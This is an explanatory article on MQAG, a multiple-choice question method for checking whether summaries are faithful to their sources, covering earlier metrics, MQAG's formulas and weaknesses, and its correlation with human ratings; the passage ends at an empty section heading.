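# Mark Gales and MQAG: checking summaries against their sources with multiple-choice questions

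## What problem was MQAG meant to solve?

MQAG (Multiple-choice Question Answering and Generation) is a method for testing whether a summary agrees with its source document. It generates multiple-choice questions, has a question-answering model answer them once using the source and once using the summary, and measures how much the two sets of answer probabilities differ. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (*MQAG*, 2023) developed it at the University of Cambridge to catch a kind of error that became more common with programs that write summaries in their own words.

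Older summarisation programs were mostly extractive. They copied whole sentences from the source, so they could omit facts but seldom misstated them. Abstractive programs rephrase the source and can combine the wrong details. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of an article about the death of the world's oldest person, a few weeks after her 117th birthday. The article gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898, but the generated summary gave that as the date of her death. The summary was fluent, and every word in it appeared in the article.

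Researchers call such unsupported content hallucination, and it was very common around 2020. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset built to force rephrasing. Depending on the system, between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated. This is partly because an XSum "summary" is really the article's opening sentence, where journalists put facts that they do not repeat further down. By the same measure, 77% of the journalists' own sentences contained hallucinations. But rephrasing also seems to make summaries less faithful. Durmus and colleagues had people judge one system trained on two datasets. Its sentences scored about 70% for faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries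 stay close to the source's wording, and about 40% on XSum.

### Faithful to the source, or true

Maynez and colleagues distinguished two standards that people easily confuse. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true, whether or not the source mentions it. One of their BBC articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but doesn't give the year of the election. A summary that mentions the "2016" election is factual but unfaithful. The reverse happens when a summary repeats a source's mistake.

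There was no settled standard for summaries to meet, and Maynez and colleagues themselves were willing to accept additions that were true. Manakul and colleagues chose faithfulness. They explained that "consistent" can mean different things to different readers, so they adopted the narrower definition and excluded outside facts, even valid ones. This definition also suits the tool, because two texts are enough to decide whether one supports the other, while checking whether "2016" is correct requires an outside source such as an encyclopedia. The drawback is that a faithfulness checker marks down additions that are helpful and correct. This mattered little with the 2020 systems that Maynez and colleagues studied, because over 90% of the material they added from outside the source was false. It probably matters more as models encode more knowledge. Even in that study, the system first trained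 on a large body of general text got more of its additions right than the others did.

### How researchers test a checking method

A checking method needs a check of its own, and the usual one is agreement with people. Human readers rate a set of summaries, the method scores the same summaries, and researchers compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists. With $m_i$ for the method's score of summary $i$, $h_i$ for the human rating, and bars for averages,

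$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the scores rise in a straight line with the ratings, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when the scores fall in a straight line as the ratings rise. It depends only on the scores' relative positions, so a method that scores every summary between 0.90 and 0.95 can still reach a correlation of 1, but would be useless to someone who wanted a pass mark.

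The human ratings behind these figures are rough. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, collected two sets of ratings that MQAG's developers later used, covering 235 summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 239 from XSum. Three crowd workers judged whether each sentence of a summary was consistent with the article, and the summary's rating was the share of its sentences that the majority judged consistent. Agreement among the workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 for XSum. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in the survey *Trust but Verify*, conclude from such numbers that perfect correlation with human judgement may be an unrealistic goal.

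The level at which the correlation is calculated also matters. A summary-level correlation uses the scores of individual summaries. A system-level correlation uses each summarisation program's average score over many documents, which reduces noise but may leave only a dozen or so points to correlate.

### Overlap, triples and entailment

The oldest approach is to count shared words. ROUGE, the field's standard score since 2004, measures how many words or short word sequences two texts have in common. It was built to compare a machine's summary with one written by a person. In ordinary use there is no human summary, so a checker must compare the machine's summary with the source. Wang and colleagues show the weakness of counting words by adding "not" after "am" in the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". All seven original words also appear in the eight-word version, so the two sentences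 get a single-word ROUGE score of about 0.93 even though they contradict each other.

BERTScore allows looser matches between words. It uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers computed from the word and its context, then pairs every word in one text with the word in the other whose vector is most similar. This gives credit for synonyms, but also for text that is merely on a similar topic. Durmus and colleagues found a score of 83% between a source sentence about the rarity of the black poplar in Britain and a summary about Northern Irish trees on a Welsh list of the year's best trees.

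Another approach compares facts instead of words. A program extracts triples of subject, relation and object from both texts, and the score is the share of the summary's triples that also occur in the source. This works only if different phrasings of a fact yield the same triple. "Goldsmith beat Boff" and "Boff lost to Goldsmith" do not, unless the program uses a fixed list of relations. In that case, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, it misses any relation that isn't on the list. When Maynez and colleagues tried triples on XSum, every summarisation system scored badly and the scores did not distinguish between them.

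Entailment models come closest to the definition of faithfulness. Such a model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The probability that it follows is the score. These models are usually trained on pairs of single sentences, which are very different from a whole article paired with a summary. The score is also easy to game, since a summary that copies the article's first sentence will always pass. And a single score for a whole summary doesn't show where the errors are.

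The early evidence on entailment is contradictory. Maynez and colleagues found that it matched human judgements of faithfulness better than any other method they tried, with a rank correlation of 0.43, against 0.20 for single-word ROUGE and 0.04 for a question-answering method. Durmus and colleagues, using a different entailment model and different ratings, found no significant correlation for entailment on either of their datasets. Question answering did best in their tests, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.26. These figures probably depend on the particular models used at least as much as on the ideas behind them, and the same is probably true of MQAG's results.

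### Span-based question answering

The question-answering methods are based on the idea that if two texts contain the same information, a reader should get the same answers from both. Wang and colleagues illustrate their method, QAGS, with a report of a rugby match. In the generated summary, Kevin Sinfield scores his first try of the season.

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers, among them "Kevin Sinfield".
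2. A question generator receives the summary and one of these answers, and produces a question that the answer fits: "Who scored their first try of the season?"
3. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the source and extracts a stretch of text, or span. Here it finds "Joel Moon".
4. The method compares the wording of the two answers and averages the result over all questions.

QAGS uses 20 questions per summary and has the same model answer them from both the source and the summary. Durmus and colleagues' FEQA works almost the same way, except that it compares the answer from the source directly with the phrase chosen in step 1. QuestEval (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) adds questions generated from the source to check whether the summary has left out anything important, and learns which of those questions should get more weight.

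This was an advance because people can read the questions and see that the summary names the wrong try-scorer. The weak point is the last step, comparing the answers, which is usually done with token F1. This measure calculates the share of each answer's words that appear in the other and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares.

In an invented example, a source says "Shopkeepers complained on Tuesday morning, and the council dropped the bus lane", and an abstractive summary says "Objections from local traders on Wednesday morning sank the bus lane". If we ask who objected, the source's answer is "shopkeepers" and the summary's is "local traders". These mean the same thing but share no words, so F1 is 0. If we ask when they objected, the answers are "Tuesday morning" and "Wednesday morning". These contradict each other but share one of their two words, so F1 is 0.5. The correct paraphrase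 therefore scores lower than the mistake. This will happen more often the more freely a summary rephrases its source, and freely rephrased summaries most need checking.

Scialom and colleagues point out that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" get an F1 score of 0, although one abbreviates the other. They avoided this problem for questions drawn from the source by measuring only whether the summary contained any answer. They kept F1 for the consistency check, where the content of the answer matters.

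Wang and colleagues checked 400 QAGS questions on XSum by hand. For 8% of them, the model answered correctly from both the article and the summary, but F1 failed to match the answers. Durmus and colleagues put the figure at 16% in a sample of 100. Those are substantial rates, but misreading was a bigger source of error in the QAGS sample, where the model gave a wrong answer from the article 32.5% of the time.

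Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, give another reason for caution. They replaced F1 with LERC, a model trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. For "emergency responders" and "paramedics", F1 gave a score of 0 and LERC gave 0.62. But using LERC in FEQA did not improve the method's agreement with human raters. They attribute this to the summaries in their test, which copied so heavily from the source that paraphrased answers were rare. If they are right, solving the wording problem should help mainly with highly abstractive summaries.

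The way questions are written can also cause errors that comparing answers cannot fix. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, describe a summary whose writer has collected matchbox labels for the past 15 years. The source supports the labels but doesn't mention the 15 years. A question meant to test the labels becomes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The source doesn't contain an answer, so the method marks the true part of the summary as false. This may do little harm when judging the whole summary, which does contain an error, but it prevents the method from showing where the error is. MQAG in its main form also writes its questions from the summary, so it can fail in the same way.

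MQAG changes the form of the answer. Wang and colleagues had already defined their general formula as a comparison of two probability distributions over answers, but in practice they kept only the most probable span from each text and compared the words. Probabilities are hard to compare across spans from two different texts, because the candidates in one may not occur in the other. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem by giving both texts the same short list of options.

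### A method from an examinations group

Mark Gales, the senior member of the team, is a professor of information engineering at Cambridge who came to language models from speech research. He completed a doctorate on robust speech recognition in 1995, worked at IBM, and returned to the Department of Engineering in 1999, according to the department's *Speech recognition expert honoured as ISCA Fellow*. He also works in the ALTA Institute, which, according to Cambridge Language Sciences' *The Institute for Automated Language Teaching and Assessment*, dates from 2013 and studies automated language teaching and testing with funding from the university's English examinations business. Gales supervised Potsawee Manakul's doctoral thesis, *Improving Abstractive Summarization and Information Consistency Assessment*, which presents MQAG and then extends the idea to SelfCheckGPT, a method for detecting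 hallucinations in large language models' answers.

This group had already developed much of what MQAG needed. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) studied how to measure a model's uncertainty when its output is a whole sentence, as in translation or speech recognition. Raina and Gales (2022) began *Answer Uncertainty and Unanswerability in Multiple-Choice Machine Reading Comprehension* with exams that use negative marking, where candidates benefit from knowing when not to answer. They found that a model's uncertainty identified unanswerable questions better than a system built with an explicit "none of the above" option. Later that year, in *Multiple-Choice Question Generation*, Raina and Gales (2022) trained a model to write a question, a correct answer and wrong options from a passage, as practice material for learners of English.

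In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained a model to answer exam questions without seeing the passage. It got 57% right on a large set of English exams, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Questions that can be answered without the passage are poor exam questions, and they can also mislead a faithfulness checker such as MQAG. A model that answers from general knowledge will give the same answer whichever text it reads, so the source and summary will seem to agree even when they don't.

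Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the part of the university that publishes books and sets exams, helped fund MQAG. Its models were trained on RACE, a collection of questions from English exams in China. An ordinary reading test measures candidates by giving them all the same passage, whereas MQAG gives the same answering model different passages.

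## How does MQAG turn a summary into a score?

Manakul and colleagues treat the information in a text as the set of questions a reader could answer from it. On this view, a faithful summary answers only questions that its source also answers. MQAG compares the answers from the two texts but doesn't separately check whether the source contains an answer, which causes several of its weaknesses.

### Writing and answering the questions

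One article in the test data reports that three armed men robbed a security van outside a bank in central Glasgow. The machine-written summary puts the robbery at a bank in Edinburgh. MQAG checks a summary like this in three steps, with a separately trained model for each.

1. A question generator reads the summary and writes a question with its answer. One of its questions was "The robbery happened in _", with the answer "Edinburgh".
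2. A distractor generator reads the summary, the question and the answer, and writes three distractors, or wrong options. Here it wrote "a bank", "a shop" and "a small town".
3. An answering model reads the source and divides a probability of 1 among the four options. It then does the same with the summary.

| Option | Probability from the source | Probability from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 0.077 | 0.687 |
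| a bank | 0.895 | 0.295 |
| a shop | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| a small town | 0.010 | 0.018 |

Both generators are versions of T5-large, a language model with 738 million parameters that turns one piece of text into another. Manakul and colleagues first tried having a single model write the question and all four options together, but its distractors were often poor. They got better ones by dividing the work:

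$$P_G(q,\mathbf{o}\mid y)=P_{G1}(q,a\mid y)\;P_{G2}(\mathbf{o}_{\setminus a}\mid q,a,y)$$

Here $y$ is the summary, $q$ is the question, $a$ is its answer, and $\mathbf{o}$ is the full list of options. $G1$ is the question generator, and $G2$ is the distractor generator, which generates $\mathbf{o}_{\setminus a}$, the options other than $a$.

The distractor generator was trained on RACE, the collection of English exam questions. The question generator comes in two versions, one trained on RACE and the other on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. SQuAD answers are always exact excerpts from the article, while RACE answers often rephrase the passage. The SQuAD version therefore more often generates questions whose answers appear word for word in the summary.

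The answering model is Longformer-large, also trained on RACE. It can read 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. RoBERTa, an alternative that Manakul and colleagues tried, answered slightly more RACE questions correctly (85% against 82%) but can read only 512 tokens, so it would miss most of a long source. Even Longformer is too short for some of the test data, which includes podcast transcripts averaging 5,950 words. Longformer reads the text, the question and one option at a time, and gives that option a score $z_k$. A function called softmax then turns the four scores into probabilities:

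$$P_A(o_k\mid q,\text{text})=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{z_j}}$$

### From answers to a score

With $x$ for the source, and $D$ for a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the inconsistency between source and summary is

$$\mathcal{I}(x,y)=\int D\big(P_A(\mathbf{o}\mid q,x),\,P_A(\mathbf{o}\mid q,y)\big)\,P_G(q,\mathbf{o}\mid y)\,d\mathbf{o}\,dq$$

The integral is the average distance over every question and set of options that the generators could write, weighted by how likely they are to write it. Nobody can compute this exactly, so MQAG samples $N$ questions and takes their plain average:

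$$\mathcal{I}(x,y)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(P_A(\mathbf{o}^{(i)}\mid q^{(i)},x),\,P_A(\mathbf{o}^{(i)}\mid q^{(i)},y)\big)$$

The score is $1-\mathcal{I}(x,y)$, so a higher score means better agreement. The formula compares only the two sets of probabilities and does not use the option that the question generator marked as correct.

Manakul and colleagues used 50 questions per summary. At about three seconds per question on an older graphics processor, that takes about two and a half minutes. If the questions are independent and each distance lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average distance is at most 0.07.

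Averaging can also hide an error. Suppose that 5 of the 50 questions concern a false detail and have a distance of 0.6, while the other 45 have a distance of 0.02. The average is 0.078, so the summary scores 0.92 despite the error. To find the error, a reader has to look at the individual questions.

MQAG can also generate its questions from the source. Manakul and colleagues call the version with questions from the summary MQAG-Sum, and the version with questions from the source MQAG-Src. MQAG-Sum tests whether the source supports the summary's contents, which is faithfulness. MQAG-Src tests how much of the source's information the summary includes. The Glasgow article, for instance, describes the getaway car as a white Seat Leon. A question about the car would lower the MQAG-Src score, because the summary doesn't mention it, but leaving out the car is not an error. MQAG-F1 combines the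 two scores through their harmonic mean:

$$\text{MQAG-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{MQAG-Sum}\times\text{MQAG-Src}}{\text{MQAG-Sum}+\text{MQAG-Src}}$$

A summary that scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for coverage gets 0.55 overall, lower than the ordinary average of 0.65. MQAG-Sum is the main version, and "MQAG" refers to it below unless another version is named.

### Four measures of distance

Manakul and colleagues tried four choices for $D$. In the table, $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ given the source, and $s_k$ is its probability given the summary.

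| Distance | Definition | Range | Robbery question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | $\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/s_k)$ | 0 to infinity | about 0.9 (infinite if 0.000 is exact) |
| One-best | 0 if the same option is most probable both times, otherwise 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\lvert p_k-s_k\rvert$ | 0 to 1 | 0.618 |
| Hellinger | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_k(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{s_k})^2}$ | 0 to 1 | 0.49 |

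Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the robbery question, the four differences are 0.610, 0.600, 0.018 and 0.008, and half their sum is 0.618. Nearly all of it moves between "a bank" and "Edinburgh". If this were the only question, the summary would score 0.382.

KL divergence divides by the summary's probabilities, so it is infinite if an option has zero probability under the summary but not under the source. The table of answers shows 0.000 for "a shop", but this must be rounded, because softmax never produces an exact zero. The true divergence is therefore finite. It is 0.88 if the probability was just under 0.0005, and 0.95 if it was 0.00001.

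KL divergence's lack of an upper limit is still a problem. If a question has two options, and the source gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the summary gives it 0.001, the KL divergence is 5.9. That question then counts as much in the average as almost six questions with the maximum total variation, and it can even make the final score negative.

One-best has the opposite fault of ignoring how sure the model is. If the model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options when given the source, and 49 to 51 when given the summary, the one-best distance is 1 even though the probabilities are almost identical, with a total variation distance of 0.02.

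Like total variation, Hellinger distance is bounded and changes smoothly, but it gives more weight to changes in probabilities near zero. When the probability of one option in a two-option question goes from 0.50 to 0.52, the Hellinger distance is 0.014. When it goes from 0 to 0.02, the distance is 0.10. Total variation is 0.02 in both cases. Manakul and colleagues chose total variation as their main distance because it agreed slightly better with human ratings on average.

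### Discarding bad questions

Some generated questions are so vague that even the summary doesn't settle them. MQAG looks for these by measuring how widely the answering model spreads its probability when it reads the summary. The measure is the effective number of options,

$$\mathcal{N}_y(q,\mathbf{o})=2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_k s_k\log_2 s_k$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers. The result is 1 if one option has all the probability, 2 if two options share it equally, and 4 if all four do. MQAG discards a question if the result is above 2.0. On average, this leaves about 36 of 50 questions from the SQuAD version and about 30 from the RACE version.

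The robbery question has an entropy of 0.996, so its effective number of options is 1.99. That is so close to the threshold that rounding matters. If the true probability of "a shop" were 0.0004, the figure would be just over 2 and MQAG would discard a question that exposes the summary's error. The probability is spread out because two of the options are right (the summary puts the robbery both in Edinburgh and at a bank), not because the question is particularly vague.

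Newer models also divide probability unevenly among several right answers. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three commercial models that return probabilities for a list of options. When a list contained two or more correct options, the gap between the most and least probable correct options averaged 55 to 74 percentage points. Even five identical copies of a correct option got unequal probabilities, partly because of their position in the list. MQAG's answering model would give identical options equal probabilities, because it scores each one separately. But when two texts both support "Edinburgh" and "a bank", it can still give "Edinburgh" the higher probability after reading one text and "a bank" the higher probability after reading the other. MQAG would count this as a disagreement.

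Entropy is also a rough guide to whether a question has an answer. Raina and Gales had already used it to judge questions generated for language learners, and their earlier experiments on unanswerable questions show its limits. They took RACE questions and removed the right answer from a quarter of them. Using entropy to find these questions gave an F1 score of 57, compared with 40 for flagging every question. More than half of the questions it flagged did have an answer among the options. A model trained with "none of the above" as an option scored 70. The advantage they reported for uncertainty was in overall accuracy on ReClor, a smaller set of logic questions.

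### When the right answer is not an option

In the robbery example, both generators worked from the summary, so neither saw the word "Glasgow", and the right answer according to the source was missing from the options. MQAG registered a disagreement only because the options happened to include "a bank", which gave the answering model another answer to assign probability to.

Since the model scores each option separately, removing one leaves the others in the same proportions. Without "a bank", the source's probabilities would be 0.73 for Edinburgh, 0.17 for a shop and 0.10 for a small town. The summary's would be 0.97 for Edinburgh, 0.03 for a small town and close to 0 for a shop. The one-best distance would fall from 1 to 0, and total variation from 0.618 to 0.24. The effective number of options would be only 1.13, so the question would easily pass the filter. The summary would still have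 the wrong city, but its MQAG score would indicate fair agreement with the source.

Letting the distractor generator read the source as well would be an obvious repair, since it could then include "Glasgow" as an option. MQAG-Src wouldn't solve the problem, because its options come from the source and might leave out "Edinburgh".

Models don't reliably show uncertainty when the right option is missing. Using the source, the answering model gave "a bank" a probability of 0.895. Its effective number of options was 1.51, lower than the 1.99 it had using the summary, even though the summary's answer was on the list. Munot found similar confidence in current models. When no option was correct, the top option had an average probability between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and dataset. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the right option from questions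 about videos. Unless the instructions or the options hinted that there might be no right answer, none of their models detected the omission more than 5% of the time.

Adding "none of the above" to the answer options might help, but probably least when the distractors are plausible, as MQAG's are meant to be. In Munot's tests, models chose it at least 93% of the time when the other options were picked at random from the dataset, but only 7% to 37% of the time for legal cases with plausible wrong options.

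### When the source has no answer

Suppose a summary gives a robber's age as 30, but the source gives no age. Given the summary, the model puts nearly all its probability on "30". The source provides no basis for an answer, but the model's probabilities must still add up to 1. If it spreads them evenly over four options, total variation is 0.75, which is a clear warning. If it puts 0.9 on "30", total variation is only about 0.1. If it puts nearly all its probability on another age, total variation is close to 1. The same unsupported detail can therefore get almost any penalty, depending on how the model answers without evidence.

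The filter doesn't catch this because it uses only the answers from the summary. Applying it to the source too would make matters worse, because it would discard questions that the summary answers and the source doesn't, which are evidence of unsupported additions. MQAG would instead need to detect that the source has no answer and count this as a disagreement.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) later added a model that estimates whether a text can answer a question, and used it to give less weight to texts that probably can't. In a faithfulness check, this weighting would make unsupported additions count for less.

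A newer answering model may not solve the problem by itself. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested whether models with access to retrieved documents decline questions they lack the information to answer. It found no significant relationship across 27 models between a model's release date and how often it correctly declined.

The model's answers in such cases aren't random either, because it can use general knowledge. Liusie and colleagues looked at the 100 exam questions where their model was most certain without seeing the passage. It answered 99% of these correctly, and three graduate students who hadn't seen the passages either averaged 92%. One question was about whom the Make-A-Wish charity helps, and only one option mentioned sick children.

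Some questions can be answered without the passage because their distractors are weak, such as a boy's name among the options for someone's sister. A model trained on the options alone got 42% right. Careful question writing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023), a model without the passages got about 50% right on Cambridge's own test questions, compared with 59% on RACE and related exams. MQAG's distractors are machine-generated, so they may well be easier to rule out.

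Another generated question about the robbery was what kind of place the robbers had struck, with the options "bank", "security guard", "school" and "mosque". The answering model gave "bank", the correct answer, a probability of 0.98 from the source and 0.995 from the summary. With no text at all, it still gave "bank" 0.72. If the source had not mentioned the place, and the model had answered as it did with no text, total variation would have been 0.28, so the summary would have lost little for a detail that its source didn't support. If the model had instead spread its probability evenly over the four options, total variation would have been about 0.75.

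This makes it harder to distinguish faithfulness from factuality. A model that has learned when London's mayoral election took place will probably choose "2016" even when it is given the Zac Goldsmith article, which doesn't mention the year. MQAG would then pass an addition that is true but unfaithful. It would also tend to pass plausible false additions, which summarisation programs are likely to produce because they too learn from large amounts of ordinary text.

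Liusie and colleagues' work suggests a partial remedy. They compared a model's entropy with and without the passage to see how much the passage contributed to the answer. MQAG could run its answering model on each question with no text and discard the questions that the model already answers with confidence. But if robbers had struck a mosque and the summary changed it to a bank, the model might be confident of "bank" before reading anything, and this check would discard the question that reveals the mistake.

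## How well does MQAG agree with human judges?

Manakul and colleagues presented MQAG at a conference in November 2023. They tested it on summaries from older programs, such as a 2018 system for CNN/DailyMail and an early version of the language model BART for XSum. The results therefore compare MQAG with other methods of its time on the kinds of errors those older programs made.

The human ratings come from five sets. One of them has two kinds of rating, which makes six tasks.

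| Set | Summaries | What people rated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAG-CNNDM | 235, from one system | Share of sentences consistent with the source | Summary-level |
| QAG-XSum | 239, from one system | The same | Summary-level |
| XSum-Hallucination | 2,500 | Faithfulness, word by word; factuality, for the whole summary | Summary-level |
| Podcast | 179 from each of 20 systems | Consistency, coverage and fluency combined, on a four-point scale | System-level |
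| SummEval | 100 from each of 16 systems | Consistency | System-level |

Unlike the other XSum set, QAG-XSum includes each article's opening sentence in the source. XSum removes that sentence to use as the summary, but Wang and colleagues put it back when they collected their ratings. Their raters therefore had less reason to mark a true detail as unsupported.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, give the usual formulas for the two levels of correlation. Let $m_{ij}$ be the method's score for system $i$'s summary of document $j$, and $h_{ij}$ the human rating. With $N$ systems and $M$ documents,

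$$r_{\text{system}}=\text{Corr}\Big\{\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j m_{ij},\ \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j h_{ij}\Big)\Big\}_{i=1}^{N},\qquad r_{\text{summary}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \text{Corr}\big\{(m_{ij},h_{ij})\big\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

The summary-level formula correlates the scores of different systems' summaries of the same document, then averages the correlations over documents. Manakul and colleagues give the same two formulas, but the summary-level one can't apply to the QAG sets, which have only one summary per document. Their figures for those sets must come from a single correlation across all the summaries.

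### The main results

The table shows Pearson correlations with the human ratings, using total variation and the filter for vague questions.

| Task | MQAG (SQuAD version) | MQAG (RACE version) | Best span-based method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAG-CNNDM | 0.519 | 0.502 | 0.437 (QAGS) | 0.584 (BERTScore) |
| QAG-XSum | 0.407 | 0.313 | 0.283 (FEQA) | 0.169 (entailment) |
| XSum-Hallucination, faithful | 0.324 | 0.306 | 0.421 (QuestEval) | 0.362 (entailment) |
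| XSum-Hallucination, factual | 0.292 | 0.270 | 0.197 (QuestEval) | 0.209 (entailment) |
| Podcast | 0.502 | 0.855 | 0.603 (FEQA) | 0.718 (BERTScore) |
| SummEval | 0.890 | 0.945 | 0.838 (QuestEval) | 0.645 (BERTScore) |

MQAG had the highest correlation with human judgments on four of the six tasks. The RACE version beat every earlier method on all four, and the SQuAD version did so on three. But one of those four tasks measures whether summaries are true rather than whether they match their sources, and another uses podcast ratings that mix consistency with coverage and fluency. MQAG came first on only two of the four tasks that measure faithfulness alone.

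MQAG is meant to ignore outside facts, yet on the same 2,500 summaries it beat its rivals on factuality and lost to two of them on faithfulness. The answering model's general knowledge may partly explain this, since it favours answers that are true in the world. However, the two ratings also differ in form (one is a share of words, the other a verdict on the whole summary), and MQAG's correlation with human ratings was still slightly higher for faithfulness than for factuality.

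The summary-level figures are modest. A correlation of 0.407 means that a straight line fitted to MQAG's scores accounts for about 17% of the variation in the ratings (0.407 squared), compared with 89% for a correlation of 0.945. By these measures, MQAG was much better at ranking summarisation programs than at judging whether a particular summary was faithful.

### Do the probabilities help?

Unlike the span-based methods, MQAG lists answer options and compares their probabilities. One-best uses the options but not their probabilities, so comparing it with total variation shows the effect of using the probabilities.

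With the filter on, total variation had a higher correlation than one-best in all eight summary-level comparisons (four tasks, each with two versions of MQAG). Its lead ranged from 0.002 to 0.080 and averaged 0.037. At system level, one-best did better in three of the four comparisons. The average correlation over all twelve comparisons was 0.510 for total variation and 0.503 for one-best.

Manakul and colleagues chose total variation based on results without the filter, where they reported that it had a slight average advantage. In a plain average of those twelve figures, however, one-best is ahead by 0.486 to 0.456. This is mostly due to the SQuAD version's podcast results, which were 0.677 with one-best and 0.225 with total variation. Without the podcasts, total variation is ahead by 0.448 to 0.432.

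The difference between the two levels probably has to do with averaging. A single summary has only 30 to 40 questions after filtering, and one-best turns each into a 0 or a 1, so near-ties add a lot of noise. A system's score averages over thousands of questions, which removes most of this noise. That would explain why total variation loses its advantage at system level, but not why one-best does better there, which could be chance with only 15 or 16 systems.

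Most of MQAG's improvement over the span-based methods doesn't depend on the probabilities. With one-best, the SQuAD version scored 0.517 on QAG-CNNDM and 0.385 on QAG-XSum, compared with 0.437 and 0.283 for the best span-based methods. Total variation raised MQAG's scores only to 0.519 and 0.407. The improvement with one-best could come from the list of options or from the underlying models, which differ from those in the older methods. Separating the two effects would require a span-based method built on the same models, which Manakul and colleagues didn't include.

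### Freely rephrased summaries

If span-based methods are weak mainly because they compare the wording of answers, they should do worst on summaries that share little wording with the source. To test this, Manakul and colleagues split each XSum set in half by how much of each summary appears in the same order in its source.

| Summaries | MQAG (SQuAD) | MQAG (RACE) | QAGS | FEQA | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
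| QAG-XSum, less abstractive | 0.431 | 0.277 | 0.190 | 0.296 | 0.215 |
| QAG-XSum, more abstractive | 0.328 | 0.295 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.061 |
| XSum-Hallucination, less abstractive | 0.334 | 0.319 | 0.101 | 0.290 | 0.398 |
| XSum-Hallucination, more abstractive | 0.254 | 0.249 | 0.159 | 0.124 | 0.326 |

They concluded that the span-based methods suffered more from abstractive summaries. That is true of FEQA on both sets and of QuestEval on QAG-XSum. But on the much larger XSum-Hallucination set, QuestEval's correlation fell by 0.072, about as much as MQAG's (0.080 and 0.070), and QAGS's rose. QuestEval remained the best method on the more abstractive half. The halves of QAG-XSum have only about 120 summaries each, so the standard error of each correlation is about 0.09, and a difference of 0.1 between the halves could easily be chance. These results give weak support to the argument that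 motivated MQAG.

### What the questions contribute

Filtering out vague questions raised the correlation for both versions on all six tasks. The gain was usually small (from 0.309 to 0.313 for the RACE version on QAG-XSum), but the SQuAD version's podcast result more than doubled, from 0.225 to 0.502.

Correlations with human judgements also rose steadily as Manakul and colleagues increased the number of questions from 1 to 50, and hadn't quite levelled off at 50. Wang and colleagues had seen the same pattern with QAGS on CNN/DailyMail, where the correlation was 0.42 with 5 questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50.

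The running time rises in proportion to the number of questions. At two and a half minutes per summary on an older graphics processor, the 1,600 SummEval summaries take about 67 hours and the 3,580 podcast summaries about six days. Newer hardware would cut these times, but a method that needs 50 questions per summary will still be slower than one that reads the two texts once.

Using a smaller question generator did not clearly reduce agreement with human judges. In a test with 20 questions per summary, T5-base, which has less than a third of T5-large's parameters, correlated better with human judgments on QAG-XSum (0.293 against 0.229) and SummEval, but worse on podcasts (0.647 against 0.772). Manakul and colleagues suggest that the smaller model is less predictable and so generates more varied questions. The amount of text the answering model could process mattered more. With T5-large generating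 the questions, replacing Longformer with RoBERTa, which processes less of each transcript, cut the podcast correlation from 0.772 to 0.350.

They also had GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, write the questions without special training. It did worse than their own generators, scoring 0.392 on QAG-CNNDM against 0.508 for the SQuAD version, and 0.130 on QAG-XSum against 0.396. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because they requested 50 questions per text but got them for only about 26% of the texts, with 20 for the rest. Having fewer questions may explain part of the gap, but probably not all, since T5-large scored 0.229 on QAG-XSum with 20. The result is also weak evidence about later language models, which follow such instructions far more reliably.

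MQAG-Src mostly agreed poorly with the ratings, as one would expect of a measure of coverage. The SQuAD version scored 0.272 on QAG-CNNDM and 0.017 on QAG-XSum. The podcast ratings do include coverage, and there the SQuAD version of MQAG-Src scored higher than the unfiltered MQAG-Sum, 0.470 to 0.225. But the RACE version scored lower, 0.144 to 0.770, so coverage alone can't explain the podcast results. MQAG-F1 was within 0.02 of MQAG-Sum on every summary-level task.

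### Small samples and missing rivals

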